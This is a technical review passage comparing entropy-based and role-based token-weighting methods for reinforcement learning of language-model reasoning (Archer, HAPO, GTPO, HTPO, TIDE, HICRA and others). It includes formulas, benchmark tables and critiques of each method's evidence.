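Equal clipping bounds can affect tokens unequally, but a designer can also set unequal bounds deliberately. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present Archer, a method that sets the bounds according to entropy. They argue that confident tokens mostly carry facts and basic skills, which training should preserve, while uncertain tokens carry the reasoning, which it should change. Masking the confident tokens would protect them from direct updates but also discard their training signal.

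Archer ranks the tokens within each response by uncertainty and treats the top fifth differently from the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a single threshold for the whole batch can label as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy response as uncertain.

| Setting | Uncertain fifth | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the importance ratio | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0 | 0.001 |

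The KL penalty measures how far the model's distribution $p$ has moved from the starting model's distribution $q$, as $\sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$. If the starting model gave one token 95% and the only alternative 5%, raising the first token's probability to 99.9% gives a penalty of 0.046 nats, and lowering it to 80% gives 0.14 nats. The penalty therefore discourages gains in confidence as well as losses. Unlike clipping, which applies only within a batch, it applies over the whole of training.

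The table gives average accuracy in percent over six maths benchmarks. The GRPO baseline used DAPO's bounds and no KL penalty.

| Starting model | GRPO | Entropy mask | Advantage Reweighting with Lopti | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5 | – | – | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.8 | – | – | 74.6 |

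Archer scored 4.6 to 5.8 points higher than GRPO, and 2.1 and 2.6 points higher than the entropy mask. On programming problems, it gained 3.0 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.1 points with 4 billion.

Keeping the confident tokens explains only a small part of this gain. When Liu, Wang and colleagues changed only the gradients of those tokens, by masking them, Qwen3-4B reached 66.0% accuracy and kept 4.4 points of its 5.5-point gain over GRPO.

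On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% when trained with Archer and 26.0% with GRPO. Removing Archer's penalty lowered the score to 26.6%, with a rapid fall in entropy and more repetitive text, and making the penalty five times stronger lowered it to 26.2%. Widening the bounds for uncertain tokens, from an allowed change of 0.5 to 0.6, lowered the score to 26.0%, and giving all tokens bounds of 0.8 to 1.2 lowered it to 27.7%. Archer's advantage on this test thus depends on a fairly narrow range of settings, chosen on the same benchmark. Training made only two updates per batch, so the bounds could take effect in just one of them.

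These tests are better evidence that the combination of settings works than that the explanation for it is correct. None of the benchmarks measures factual recall, so they can't show that the penalty preserved knowledge.

Archer did worse when another group tested it. In Liu and colleagues' comparison for Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization, it scored below plain DAPO on all three models: 37.0% against 38.3% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 45.6% against 47.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 49.2% against 50.0% on Qwen3-8B. It still beat plain GRPO by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

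Liu and colleagues attribute this to Archer's lower bound, which lets an uncertain token's probability fall by half within a batch. With tokens pooled across responses, longer wrong responses dominate the update, and uncertain tokens lose probability quickly. Entropy then collapses and responses get shorter. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that a looser lower bound reduces entropy. In Archer's own tests, entropy also fell slightly faster when the bounds for uncertain tokens were wider. Raising only the upper bound for those tokens would avoid the problem. But the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who may have tuned Archer less carefully than its own developers did.

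### A strong penalty on confident tokens

SENT, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses the same kind of penalty as Archer, but it is meant to stop the model from becoming more certain where it is already confident, rather than to protect knowledge. The penalty has a weight of 0.5, 500 times Archer's, on the least uncertain 80% of tokens, and the rest have no penalty. The weight rises to 2 for the 0.02% of tokens with the highest values of the covariance score used in Clip-Cov.

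SENT also changes the order of the training problems. Before training, Cao and colleagues sample several answers to each problem and compute the entropy over the distinct final answers. The model trains first on the half of the problems with more consistent answers, then on the other half. The table separates the effects of the method's two parts on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over six maths benchmarks and 16 answers per problem.

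| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 35.4 |
| Entropy mask | 42.6 |
| Ordered problems only | 42.1 |
| Penalty only, same weight for all confident tokens | 42.3 |
| Penalty only, higher weight for high covariance | 43.3 |
| Full method | 43.8 |

The full method gained 8.4 points over GRPO, but ordering the problems gained 6.7 points without changing how any token was treated. GRPO also lowered accuracy below the untrained model's, perhaps because training responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. Much of each method's gain may therefore come from avoiding this drop. The penalty alone scored only 0.7 points higher than the entropy mask, which also avoided the drop.

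The results on larger models support the full method more strongly. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 42.2%, compared with 38.7% for GRPO and 38.8% for the entropy mask. On Qwen3-14B, where GRPO was the only baseline, it beat GRPO by 5.3 points across five of the six benchmarks. That figure excludes MATH500, where SENT's two scores are identical to its scores on AMC 2023, which looks like a copying error. Cao and colleagues tested the two parts separately only on the smallest model, so these results don't show whether the penalty caused the larger gains.

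The entropy curves have the same problem. Under SENT, entropy fell while the model trained on the easier half of the problems and rose when it moved to the harder half. Failed responses tend to have higher entropy than successful ones, so harder problems could have raised average entropy even without a penalty.

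## Continuous weights, and methods that disagree on their direction

A mask with an entropy cut-off of 0.672 nats gives full weight to a token at 0.68 nats and none to one at 0.66, although the model is about equally uncertain at both. Several groups have avoided this jump by making the weight change gradually with entropy, as CreditFilter does. But they disagree about which tokens should get more weight, especially in wrong responses.

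Liu and colleagues based Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization (HAPO), first released in September 2025, on the observation that words with the same stem often occur at both high and low entropy. A mask that keeps only high-entropy tokens could therefore include "since" in the update when the model is uncertain about the word and exclude it when the model is confident. They conclude that low-entropy tokens should stay in the update without dominating it, because these tokens include useful reasoning words and stabilise training.

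The twin words are weaker support for keeping confident tokens than they seem. Training can only improve the choice at a position, and where the model writes "since" automatically, it has almost no choice to improve, however important the word is elsewhere. A better reason to keep confident tokens is that their gradients can correct small losses of confidence.

### One entropy scale, four adjustments

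HAPO first converts each token's entropy to a number $\tilde h$ between −1 and 1. It starts from the logarithm of the entropy:

$$h_{i,t} = \frac{\ln H_{i,t} - Q}{\sigma}.$$

Here $Q$ is the log-entropy that separates the most uncertain fifth of the batch from the rest, and $\sigma$ measures the spread of the log-entropies. Dividing the positive values by the largest and the negative values by the absolute value of the lowest gives $\tilde h$. The published formula has an extra minus sign for the negative values, which contradicts the stated range. Because of the logarithm, a token can have low entropy without getting a value close to −1. For example, if $Q$ corresponds to 0.672 nats and the most confident token in the batch has an entropy of a millionth of a nat, a token at 0.01 nats gets −0.31.

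The first adjustment changes how the model samples its responses. Liu and colleagues found that a higher temperature produced more of the words they consider critical, up to a point, but lowered accuracy. HAPO therefore sets the temperature at each position to $1 + 0.1\,h_{i,t}$, using entropy statistics from the previous training step. A temperature of 1.1 turns a 60/40 choice into 59/41, and a temperature of 0.9 turns a 99/1 choice into 99.4/0.6. The second change is more noticeable because the model picks the less likely token about 40% less often.

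The second adjustment computes the advantage over tokens instead of responses. Each token carries the reward of its response, and the mean $\mu_{\text{tok}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{tok}}$ run over all the tokens in the group:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu_{\text{tok}}}{\sigma_{\text{tok}}}.$$

In the earlier example, with a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 400, the mean reward over all tokens is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each token in the correct response gets an advantage of +2 and each token in the wrong one gets −0.5, so the two responses have equal total weight, whereas under DAPO the wrong one has four times as much. Every token in a response still has the same advantage. With a large group, this method mainly changes the baseline, which doesn't change the direction of the average gradient, so any benefit should come from less noise or from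 how clipping affects the updates.

Only the third adjustment, which Liu and colleagues call differential advantage redistribution, is a token weight in the usual sense. It multiplies the advantage by $1 + \tilde h_{i,t}$ if the token is uncertain and its importance ratio is outside a neutral zone around 1, or if the token is confident and its ratio is inside that zone. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. The weight can rise to 2 for an uncertain token and fall to 0 for the most confident token in the batch. The neutral zone extends halfway to each clipping bound, from 0.9 to 1.14 at the default settings. On the first update from a batch, every ratio is 1, so the rule only lowers the weights of confident tokens.

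Liu and colleagues take a ratio far from 1 as a sign that a token needs a larger update. They also argue that the larger weight improves the signal-to-noise ratio at uncertain positions, but doubling a gradient doubles both its signal and its noise.

The fourth adjustment widens one clipping bound for each kind of token:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2\,(1 - \tilde h_{i,t}) \ \text{ if } \tilde h_{i,t} \le 0, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28\,(1 + \tilde h_{i,t}) \ \text{ if } \tilde h_{i,t} > 0.$$

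The ratio of a very uncertain token can rise to 1.56 before clipping removes its gradient, and the ratio of a very confident one can fall to 0.6. Unlike Archer, HAPO doesn't change the lower bound for uncertain tokens, to avoid the loss of entropy that Liu and colleagues saw with Archer. The wider lower bound for confident tokens is meant to let training make stray formatting and useless code less likely.

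### What each part of HAPO contributes

The table gives average accuracy in percent over six maths benchmarks, with eight answers per question.

| Model | DAPO | Entropy mask | Archer | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.3 | 38.8 | 37.0 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.0 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.1 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.0 | 23.9 | – | 27.4 |
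| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 | 25.3 | – | 27.1 |

HAPO leads DAPO by 2.0 to 4.4 points and the entropy mask by 1.8 to 3.6. The results have no error bars, but a lead on all six models is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Archer beats DAPO on only the largest of the four Qwen models.

The mask gained 0.2 points over DAPO at 8 billion parameters and 1.9 at 14 billion, which fits the trend Wang and colleagues reported (0.5 and 3.0 points). These results are useful because few groups have re-run the mask on a model this large.

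Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles with four to seven people. It solved 87.1% when trained with DAPO, 87.7% with Archer, 90.2% with the entropy mask and 92.7% with HAPO. Yang and colleagues had found that masking high-probability tokens greatly hurt performance on such puzzles. The entropy mask discards mostly the same tokens but improved the score, so the damage probably came from selecting tokens by probability rather than from leaving out confident ones. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 29.1% for DAPO, 31.5% for the mask and 34.0% for HAPO.

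The ablations, all on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, suggest that token weights account for a small part of HAPO's gain. When each part was added to DAPO alone, the temperature rule gained 1.9 points, the token-level advantage 1.6, the redistribution 1.3 and the clipping 1.1. All four together gained only 3.1 points, far less than the sum of the single gains, so their benefits overlap heavily or some of the single gains are noise. Only the redistribution and the clipping treat tokens within a response differently during the update, and together they gained 1.8 points.

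Removing the redistribution from the full method lowered the score by 0.7 points. The model scored 49.4% with neither half of the redistribution, 49.6% with only the reduction for confident tokens, 49.7% with only the increase for uncertain tokens, and 50.0% with both. These differences between single scores are too small to show which half matters. Liu and colleagues also varied the entropy cut-off and the strength of the temperature rule, and their chosen settings scored best each time, on the same benchmarks as the main results. Treating the top 70% of tokens by entropy as uncertain, instead of the top 20%, lowered the score to 47.1%, about the same as DAPO.

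### Punishing confident errors

HAPO uses the same rule in correct and wrong responses, but Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GTPO and GRPO-S* that entropy means different things in the two. They regard uncertain tokens in a correct response as successful exploration and give them extra reward. When the response is wrong, they punish confident tokens more, because they regard them as confident mistakes. Their method is called group token policy optimization (GTPO). Simoni and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different method, so a result reported for "GTPO" may refer to either.

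With Tan and colleagues' main settings, the reward for a token at position $t$ is

$$\tilde r_{i,t} = 1 + 0.1\,\frac{H_{i,t}}{\overline{H}_t} \ \text{ (correct)}, \qquad \tilde r_{i,t} = -1 - 0.1\,\frac{1/H_{i,t}}{\overline{(1/H)}_t} \ \text{ (wrong)}.$$

The bars denote averages at the same position over the correct or wrong responses, including the token's own response. The method then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed over tokens, as HAPO does.

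Suppose three responses have entropies of 1, 0.5 and 0.001 nats at position 500. If all three are correct, the bonuses are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.0002. If all three are wrong, the extra penalties are 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.30. The penalties are much more uneven than the bonuses because they depend on the inverse of the entropy, which puts nearly the whole penalty on the most confident token.

Comparing tokens across responses is also odd, because the 500th token of one response has no particular relation to the 500th token of another. Tan and colleagues' implementation even compares responses to different problems. A confident token can get a large bonus only because the other responses are more confident at that position. Tan and colleagues list comparing tokens within a response as an untested alternative.

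Tan and colleagues also claim that GTPO has the same optimum as DAPO. They first argue that the bonuses only redistribute reward, because the average bonus is the same at every position. But two rules that give the same total reward can still update the model in different directions. Their second argument assumes that the entropies of correct responses become equal as training proceeds. GTPO's bonus depends on the ratio of these entropies, though, which can be large even when both are close to zero, as with 0.01 and 0.0001.

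The table gives accuracy in percent. The GRPO-S variant gives every token in a response the same reward, adjusted by the response's average entropy.

| Model | Test | GRPO | DAPO | Entropy mask | GTPO | GRPO-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 28.4 | 21.2 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| | MATH500 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
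| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| | AIME 2025 | 17.7 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 26.9 | 25.1 |
| | MATH500 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 85.8 |

GTPO beats the baselines on every test, but GRPO-S does just as well without distinguishing between the tokens of a response, and leads on four of the six tests. GRPO-S also replaces the token ratios with an average over the response, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of token-level weights. Still, the experiments provide no evidence that GTPO benefits from them. Raising GRPO-S's entropy bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered its performance.

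### Discounting uncertain tokens in wrong responses

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, also treat correct and wrong responses differently, but for another reason. When many continuations are plausible, they argue, the one the model happened to draw is a noisy guide to what it should change. In a correct response every token took part in a success, so all of them keep their full weight. In a response with a negative advantage, their method (SA-AH-GRPO) gives token $t$ the weight

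$$w_t = \exp\Big(-\alpha \sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{H_s}{\ln V}\Big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $V$ the size of the vocabulary.

Because of the sum in this formula, a token's entropy lowers the weight of every later token by the same factor as its own, however confident the model is at those later tokens. With Qwen2.5's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, an entropy of 0.672 nats lowers each weight by less than 3%, but these reductions accumulate. A token's weight therefore depends mostly on its position, and a confident token near the end of a wrong response counts for much less than an uncertain one near the start.

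Early in the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, tokens in below-average responses had a mean weight of 0.17. The loss divides by the sum of the weights, so these responses held about a fifth of the total weight, although they contained more than half of the tokens. In effect, the method learned mostly from the better responses. This down-weighting weakened as entropy fell during training.

Chawla and colleagues ran small experiments, training adapters on 800 school-level maths problems with one random seed and testing on 500 more. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.6% before training and the same after training with either GRPO or SA-AH-GRPO. They report a baseline of 83.1%, after subtracting 1.5 points to allow for the prompt format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% with SA-AH-GRPO after 180 steps and 66.0% with GRPO after 150, with margins of error of about four points.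 At 150 steps, it scored 67.0% with SA-AH-GRPO.

The main claim is that SA-AH-GRPO makes training steadier, because reward variance was 3.6 times lower than under GRPO on the larger model. On the smaller model, it was about twice as high as under GRPO. The variances reported for GRPO are identical to the last digit for the two model sizes, which suggests a copying error, so at least one of these comparisons is unreliable.

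A more direct test applied the discount to all responses and varied its strength on the smaller model. Neither discounting nor boosting uncertain text improved the final score, which was 66.0% with neither, 64.0% to 65.4% with discounting, and 63.4% with boosting.

### Eight groups of tokens

*HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also takes prompt difficulty into account, counting a prompt as hard if more than half of its responses are wrong. It sorts tokens into eight groups by prompt difficulty, response correctness and token entropy, with the highest-entropy fifth of each response counted as uncertain. The method is meant to make the model explore on hard prompts and rely on what it knows on easy ones.

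| Response | Uncertain tokens | Confident tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, correct | Keep the gradient past the clipping bound, and boost tokens that have become less likely | Drop the most confident 0.6% |
| Hard prompt, wrong | Keep the gradient past the clipping bound | As in DAPO |
| Easy prompt, correct | Drop the most uncertain 2% | As in DAPO |
| Easy prompt, wrong | Keep the gradient past the clipping bound | As in DAPO |

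Despite the eight groups, HTPO stays close to DAPO. In a response of 10,000 tokens, it drops 0, 60 or 200 tokens. Its other changes apply only to uncertain tokens whose ratios have moved outside the usual bounds, and it treats those tokens much as CISPO does. Ratios can't move outside the bounds on the first of the four updates from each batch.

Yao and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B with three seeds per method. Starting from the base model, the average over five maths benchmarks was 41.5% for DAPO, 42.0% for the entropy mask, 45.3% for GSPO and 46.6% for HTPO. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, DAPO and GSPO both averaged 65.0%, the mask 64.9% and HTPO 67.0%. The seeds usually agreed to within a point on each benchmark, so HTPO's gain over DAPO is solid. But on the base model, GSPO, which weights the tokens of a response uniformly, gained three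 quarters as much over DAPO.

Each of the five new rules, applied alone, raised the average score on two years of AIME from 28.6% to between 30.4% and 32.6%. The rule for uncertain tokens in wrong responses to hard prompts gave the largest gain. All five together raised the average score to 36.0%.

Dropping the most confident 0.6% of tokens seems unlikely to have caused the two-point gain. Such tokens have practically no gradient, so removing 60 of them should hardly change the update. Yao and colleagues also tried dropping 0.2% and 1%, which gave 29.3% and 28.8%. Both results are close to the baseline, which is consistent with the peak at 0.6% being due to chance.

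They also prove that the groups' updates don't conflict. The proof assumes that every token's gradient, multiplied by its advantage, points in nearly the same direction, which already rules out most conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that nearly half of all tokens move against their own advantage, which makes that assumption doubtful.

### Distance from the starting model

Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, combine entropy with a measure of how far training has changed the model's predictions. If the current model gives the possible tokens probabilities $p_j$ and a fixed reference model gives them $q_j$, the squared Hellinger distance is

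$$d = 1 - \sum_j \sqrt{p_j\, q_j}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. A shift from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.11. Unlike the KL divergence, it can't become arbitrarily large, which keeps a few extreme tokens from taking all the weight.

In correct responses, a token's score is $s_t = d_t\, H_t / \ln V$, so a high score requires both uncertainty and a changed prediction. Zhang and colleagues include the entropy because a changed prediction that the model makes with confidence may be a hallucination. In wrong responses, the score is $s_t = (1 - d_t)\, H_t / \ln V$, which puts the blame on uncertain tokens where the model still follows the reference. The weight of each token in a response of $T$ tokens is then

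$$w_t = T\, \frac{e^{s_t/0.5}}{\sum_{u} e^{s_u/0.5}},$$

so the weights in every response average 1.

The TIDE experiments are the best controlled in this section. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's maths problems and changed only the source of the token weights between runs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Source of the weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36 | 18 |
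| Random, with the same variance as TIDE's | 36 | 18 |
| Position in the response | 37 | 18 |
| Entropy only | 39 | 20 |
| Hellinger distance only | 40 | 21 |
| More weight on the most uncertain fifth | 41 | 22 |
| Full TIDE score | 43 | 24 |

Random weights gained nothing and weighting by position gained at most one point, while weighting by entropy alone gained two or three. This suggests that it matters which tokens get more weight. AIME 2025 is the fairer test, because Zhang and colleagues chose their settings on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, the full method beat uniform weighting by six points, or about two problems, and beat simply favouring the most uncertain fifth of tokens by less than one problem. A separate ablation without the entropy factor scored 38% and 20%. It appears to use the same rule as "Hellinger distance only", and if it does, differences of one or two points may be ordinary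 variation.

On Qwen2.5-32B, with three seeds, TIDE scored 60% and 46% on the two tests, compared with 50% and 38% for DAPO. FIPO, another method that weights tokens unequally, scored 56% and 43%. On six other benchmarks, including science questions and code, TIDE led FIPO by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the tokens with the highest weights matter. Disturbing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 for a random 5%. They didn't disturb the most uncertain 5%, so the test doesn't show that the distance helps beyond what entropy already contributes. Among tokens with large changes in prediction, 67% of the more confident ones were erroneous, compared with 23% of the more uncertain ones, which supports the reason for including entropy.

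However, the reported weights don't match the formula. An entropy of 0.672 nats, divided by $\ln V$, is 0.056. At the greatest possible distance, a token with that entropy would get at most 1.12 times the weight of a fully confident one, so the formula should give nearly uniform weights. In one worked example, Zhang and colleagues report a weight of 6.4 where the formula allows at most 2.7. They also report average normalised entropies of 0.41 to 0.47, equivalent to choosing among more than a hundred equally likely tokens at every step. Chawla and colleagues measured 0.01 to 0.04 on the same scale with other Qwen2.5 models. The code may use a different normalisation from the published one. Until this is resolved, the controls show that some entropy-based weighting worked, but not exactly which.

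### Where the rules contradict each other

The table compares how the methods change a token's weight relative to uniform weighting.

| Method | Correct, uncertain | Correct, confident | Wrong, uncertain | Wrong, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy mask | Unchanged | Zero | Unchanged | Zero |
| HAPO | Up, if the ratio has moved | Down, if the ratio hasn't moved | Up, if the ratio has moved | Down, if the ratio hasn't moved |
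| GTPO | Up | Little change | Little change | Up |
| SA-AH-GRPO | Unchanged | Unchanged | Down | Down, after uncertain text |
| HTPO, hard prompts | Up, past the clipping bound | Zero for the top 0.6% | Up, past the clipping bound | Unchanged |
| HTPO, easy prompts | Zero for the top 2% | Unchanged | Up, past the clipping bound | Unchanged |
| TIDE | Up, if the prediction has changed | Down | Up, if the prediction hasn't changed | Down |

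In correct responses, most of the methods favour uncertain tokens, and HTPO does too, except on easy prompts. The methods disagree most on wrong responses. HAPO, HTPO and TIDE punish some uncertain tokens more because the mistake probably happened at one of them. SA-AH-GRPO punishes uncertain tokens less because it treats them as noise, and GTPO moves the punishment to the confident tokens.

Evidence from outside these papers favours the first group. He and colleagues found that training on the uncertain tokens of wrong responses worked better than training on the confident ones. Zhao and colleagues measured higher forking values at uncertain positions in wrong responses too. GTPO's concern about confident mistakes is valid, because an entropy mask can't correct them directly. But most confident tokens in a wrong response are harmless, and GTPO penalises those more heavily as well. Many of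 the same tokens appear in correct responses without a matching increase in reward, so the positive and negative updates to them no longer cancel.

### How opposite rules can each report gains

Part of the conflict disappears on average. Suppose correct responses have an advantage of $+a$ and wrong ones $-b$, and a rule gives some position a weight of $w_+$ in correct responses and $w_-$ in wrong ones. If both weights depend only on the text before that position, the coefficient on the sampled token is

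$$(w_+ a + w_- b)\,R - w_- b,$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the same whichever token the model draws, so it acts as a baseline and cancels on average. Only the sum $w_+ a + w_- b$ affects the average update at that position.

When half the responses are correct, $a$ and $b$ are both 1. A rule with weights of 1.5 in correct responses and 0.5 in wrong ones then has the same average effect as the reverse, or as uniform weighting. Luo and colleagues' result implies that the average effect on entropy at that position is also the same. On a hard prompt with one correct response in sixteen, $a$ is 3.87 and $b$ is 0.26, so doubling the weight in wrong responses strengthens the average update by only 6%. The equivalence is only approximate for the real methods because they also use ratios, clipping and normalisation over whole responses, and the rules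 still differ in how much noise they add.

The baselines also had opposite problems. In Tan and colleagues' runs, DAPO's entropy collapsed, while GTPO made entropy rise again after an initial fall. In Yao and colleagues' runs on the base model, DAPO's entropy rose without improving accuracy, and HTPO kept entropy lower. HTPO's rule for uncertain tokens in wrong responses removes the effect of the lower clipping bound. According to Park and colleagues, removing that effect should reduce entropy. Each method may have corrected its own baseline's problem, and either might do harm in the other's set-up.

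The strength of the baseline also matters. DAPO with Qwen2.5-32B scored 34.1% on AIME 2024 in Tan and colleagues' comparison, which limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and 50.0% in Zhang and colleagues', which allowed 8,192. That gap is larger than any of these methods' reported gains over DAPO on that model. The entropy mask gained 7.7 points on the same test in Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter run, but 0.6 points in Tan and colleagues' short-response set-up.

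The methods also differ in the total weight they give each response. TIDE keeps the average at 1 in every response. HAPO lowers the weight of most tokens without compensating for it, so responses full of confident text count for less, and SA-AH-GRPO moves most of the weight to the better responses. Changing the balance between correct and wrong responses can add a point or two by itself, as Huang and colleagues found when they changed only the averaging rule. A random control with matched weights in each response would separate that effect from the effect of token choice. Among these methods, only TIDE comes close to having such a control.

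Tuning adds a further advantage. Yao and colleagues tried eight values for each of their two cut-offs and several difficulty thresholds, and scored them all on AIME. If eight settings were equally good and run scores had a standard deviation of one point, luck alone would put the best about 1.4 points above the average.

Yao and colleagues' test of the difficulty threshold comes closest to comparing opposite rules in the same set-up. One version treated every prompt as hard, which meant favouring uncertain tokens in correct responses, while the other treated every prompt as easy and dropped the most uncertain tokens in those responses. They averaged 33.7% and 33.5% respectively on the AIME tests, both about five points above the baseline. Both versions used the same rule for wrong responses, so that rule may explain most of the gain. Nobody has yet reversed it while keeping everything else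 fixed, so the direction of the weight in wrong responses remains largely untested.

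## Weighting tokens by their role

Researchers use entropy and token probability as proxies for a token's role in the response. A token can determine the strategy, carry out a step of a calculation or just complete a phrase. Several groups have tried to identify the role first and base the weight on it.

### Planning phrases in mathematics

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind the entropy mask) divides the tokens of a solution into planning tokens and execution tokens. Planning tokens belong to phrases that steer the solution, such as "let's try a different approach". All other tokens, including calculations and formatting, are execution tokens.

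To find the phrases automatically, they collect sequences of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions and group those with similar meanings. They keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions, because a planning phrase is useful for many problems while the details of a calculation are specific to one. The published list doesn't quite match this procedure, because it includes single words such as "but", "now" and "since". It also includes both "so" and "thus", which means that choosing between these synonyms counts as planning.

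More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Planning tokens therefore make up less than 6% of the text, so even if all of them had high entropy, they would fill less than a fifth of the high-entropy group. Entropy and the phrase list select different tokens, but these figures don't show which selection is better. The phrase list can miss a choice between two formulas that decides the answer, because the text may not use any phrase on the list.

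The case for planning tokens comes from training curves. In many of the eight models that Wang and colleagues followed, confidence in execution tokens rose first. The variety of planning phrases then grew, along with accuracy and response length. In stronger models, the first phase was short or missing. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed responses, and planning errors fell more than other errors during training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors didn't fall at all, which is hard to reconcile with an early phase of mastering basic steps.

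Their method, hierarchy-aware credit assignment (HICRA), changes the advantage of planning tokens to

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A_i + 0.2\,|\hat A_i|.$$

HICRA gives planning tokens a weight of 1.2 in correct responses and 0.8 in wrong ones. Like Dr. GRPO, it doesn't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

Because the weight depends on which phrase the model writes, it also works as a bonus for writing planning phrases. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and a planning phrase makes no difference to the outcome. The phrase's average coefficient is zero with uniform weights, but 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1 with HICRA, which is what uniform weights would give if the phrase raised the chance of success by ten percentage points. Unless the alternatives are planning phrases too, training favours the phrase as long as the chance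 of success with it is above 40%. This may partly explain why HICRA's responses had more varied planning phrases than GRPO's, a difference that Wang and colleagues present as a sign of better exploration.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.7 | 74.7 |
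| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.5 | 23.0 |

HICRA gained 2 to 4 points on the three Qwen3 models. On Llama, it gained half a point on average and scored lower on two of the six benchmarks. The Qwen2.5 result is doubtful because HICRA's scores on four benchmarks exactly match those listed for another training recipe, Open-Reasoner-Zero. On two vision-language models, HICRA's average over four benchmarks was 4.4 and 1.0 points higher than GRPO's.

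Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% when trained with an entropy bonus on all tokens, lower than with plain GRPO, though most of the gap came from one benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that exploration helps when it targets strategy. To show this, they would need a baseline that gives the same bonus to equally common phrases unrelated to planning, and they don't include one.

### Testing a fork by resampling

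A more direct test of whether a choice matters is to change it and let the model continue. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) did this in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* with Qwen3-8B, on a financial task where the model decides whether two numbers in company documents refer to the same fact.

Their method takes the five most uncertain positions in a response and tries the three most likely alternative tokens at each. It generates ten continuations from every alternative. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations end in a different final answer. In one of their examples, the model was uncertain between "company" and "company's". Entropy marks this position as a fork, although either word leads to the same reasoning. Pang and colleagues don't report how often entropy makes this kind of mistake.

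Which tokens were forks depended on how the model had learned the task. One model learned first by imitating human explanations and then by reinforcement learning. Its forks were often words about the comparison, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". A model trained only by reinforcement learning had more forks at words such as "but", "because" and "if", and it was less accurate (88.1% against 90.3%). Connecting words can therefore be real forks, but a list of planning phrases taken from mathematics would miss many of the forks in the more accurate model.

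The test starts from uncertain positions, so it misses confident mistakes. It also doesn't compare the alternatives with continuations from the original token, so it can count a position as a fork when the choice of token makes no difference. If the model's answer to a yes-or-no question is a coin flip whatever it writes, each alternative has a 38% chance of passing the test, and a position with three alternatives has a 76% chance of counting as a fork. If only a fifth of continuations change the answer, the chance per position falls to about 2%. False forks would therefore be most common on questions where the model is least sure of its answer.

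The method needs 150 continuations per response, so like the direct measurements of a fork's consequences, it takes far too much compute to run during training. Pang and colleagues use it only for analysis.

### Tool calls, where a parser can label the tokens

When a model calls an outside tool, it writes format tags, the tool's name and the parameters in a fixed layout, so a program can identify each part without guessing. *ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives different weights to these three regions and to the accompanying reasoning. Each region starts with a weight inversely proportional to its average entropy, so format tags and tool names count for more than reasoning. The entropy mask does the opposite and favors high-entropy tokens.

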